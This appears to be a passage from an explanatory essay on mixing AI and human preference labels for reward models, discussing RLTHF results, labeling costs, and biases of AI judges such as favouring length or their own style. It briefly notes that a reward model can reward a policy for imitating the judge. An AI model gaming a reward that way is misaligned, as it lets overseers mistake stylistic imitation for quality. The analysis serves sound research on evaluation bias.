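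None of these tests compares human and AI labels at equal cost. In the paper's sample budget, a human label costs $0.50, a guided AI label $0.05 and an automatically filtered pair $0.01. The $50,000 budget is meant to cover 50,000 human labels, 500,000 guided AI labels and several million filtered pairs, but the first two items alone cost $50,000. At these prices, one human label costs as much as ten guided AI labels, so a fair test would need ten times as many AI labels as human ones.

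### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

Another arrangement gives each pair to whichever labeler is likely to get it right. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on its labels. They then sorted the pairs by the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o preferred minus its score for the other. A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern of GPT-4o's choices, so the label stays. The system automatically reverses the labels on the pairs with the most negative gaps, and people label the pairs with the next most negative. It leaves out some of the uncertain pairs in the middle, repeats the human labels several times in the training data, and trains a new reward model for the next round.

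Adding human labels to a selected 6% of the HH-RLHF data raised accuracy on test comparisons from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, adding them to a selected 7% raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped far less.

The human labels weren't enough by themselves. In a smaller experiment on HH-RLHF, five rounds without any human labels ended at 75.7%. The result was 75.8% with human labels but without repeating them or leaving out doubtful pairs. The full method reached 87.7%. A few thousand corrections can evidently have little effect when a much larger number of AI labels contradict them.

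An accuracy near 90% is surprising for HH-RLHF, where even careful people often disagree with the recorded choice. The labels used as the human standard were probably more consistent than those of ordinary crowdworkers, and a team with noisier annotators would likely get lower accuracy. The number of labels also understates the human effort, because the doubtful pairs may take longest to judge.

Xu and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the policies' answers with those of the starting model.

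| Labels | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The policy trained purely on GPT-4o's labels did worst on both datasets, even though the judge was also an AI and might be expected to favour AI labels. The narrow lead over human labels is less certain because no people judged the answers.

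A more serious weakness is that the method looks for labels that break GPT-4o's pattern, so it can miss a consistent bias. If GPT-4o nearly always prefers answers with a letter, the reward model learns to prefer them too. The wrong labels then have large positive gaps and look easy. Xu and colleagues do ask people to check some of the easy pairs, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data, or at most ten pairs in a dataset of 10,000 comparisons. If 5% of the easy labels were wrong, ten checks would have only a 40% chance of finding an error. Checking 300 randomly chosen easy pairs would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error even if only 1% were wrong.

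### Biases that judges share with the models they judge

Length is the easiest of these biases to measure. In CheemsPreference, the answers GPT-4o chose average 458 characters and the ones it rejected 394, a difference of 16%, compared with 2% for the human labels. Longer answers may sometimes be better, but balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers improved the reward model, so GPT-4o probably favored length too much. Once the human-trained reward model had filtered the labels, balancing made almost no further difference, which suggests that the filter had already removed most of this bias.

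Skywork and the Chinese project behind CheemsPreference both randomised the order of answers, but this does not correct a judge's preference for a familiar style. GPT-4o wrote some of the answers that it judged for CheemsPreference, and a judge may rate its own style too highly. If the same model also writes the policy's training examples, the reward model can reward the policy for imitating the judge.

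A team can test whether a judge favors its own model family by using pairs in which only one answer comes from that family. Suppose people pick that answer 52% of the time and the judge picks it 62% of the time. The judge may have caught errors that people missed, so the team should check the facts in the pairs where the judge and people disagree. If factual errors don't explain the gap, the judge has added about 0.4 points of reward for style. Skywork combines votes from several companies' models, which reduces the effect of any one model's quirks but not of a bias they all share.

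### What a human preference still measures

Liu, Zeng and colleagues found AI models more efficient and more reliable on mathematics and code than their human annotators, who weren't experts in every subject. A human preference there mostly reflects whether the annotator noticed an error, and a model that runs the code is better at catching errors. Similarly, a tenants' team could have a model check deadlines against the official page and have people recheck a sample.

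Models do less well at judging what people value. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses. When scientists had rated one hypothesis in a pair higher than the other, the best of five models picked the higher-rated one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Disagreement among the scientists may explain part of the shortfall. Still, a team that replaced the scientists with this model would get a different choice on about 39% of these pairs.

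Even a human comparison may not measure what the team wants to know. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), a study of the gap between AI preferences and what real users engage with, showed 100 university students an AI-written answer beside one from a question-and-answer platform. The students, who didn't know which was which, said separately which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would prefer to like or endorse. Asking both questions separates judgments of style from judgments of value, but saying they would endorse an answer is still different from endorsing it.

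The same applies to the tenants' assistant, where a hired annotator can say which reply seems more reassuring, but only tenants can show which one they understood and acted on. As models take over the factual checks, it makes sense to spend more of the budget for human labels on people who resemble the users, and on random samples of the comparisons that the AI judge rates as easy. It is unknown how small that budget can be with the AI judges of 2026, because none of these projects compared human, AI and mixed labels at the same total cost and then let the intended users judge the resulting policies.
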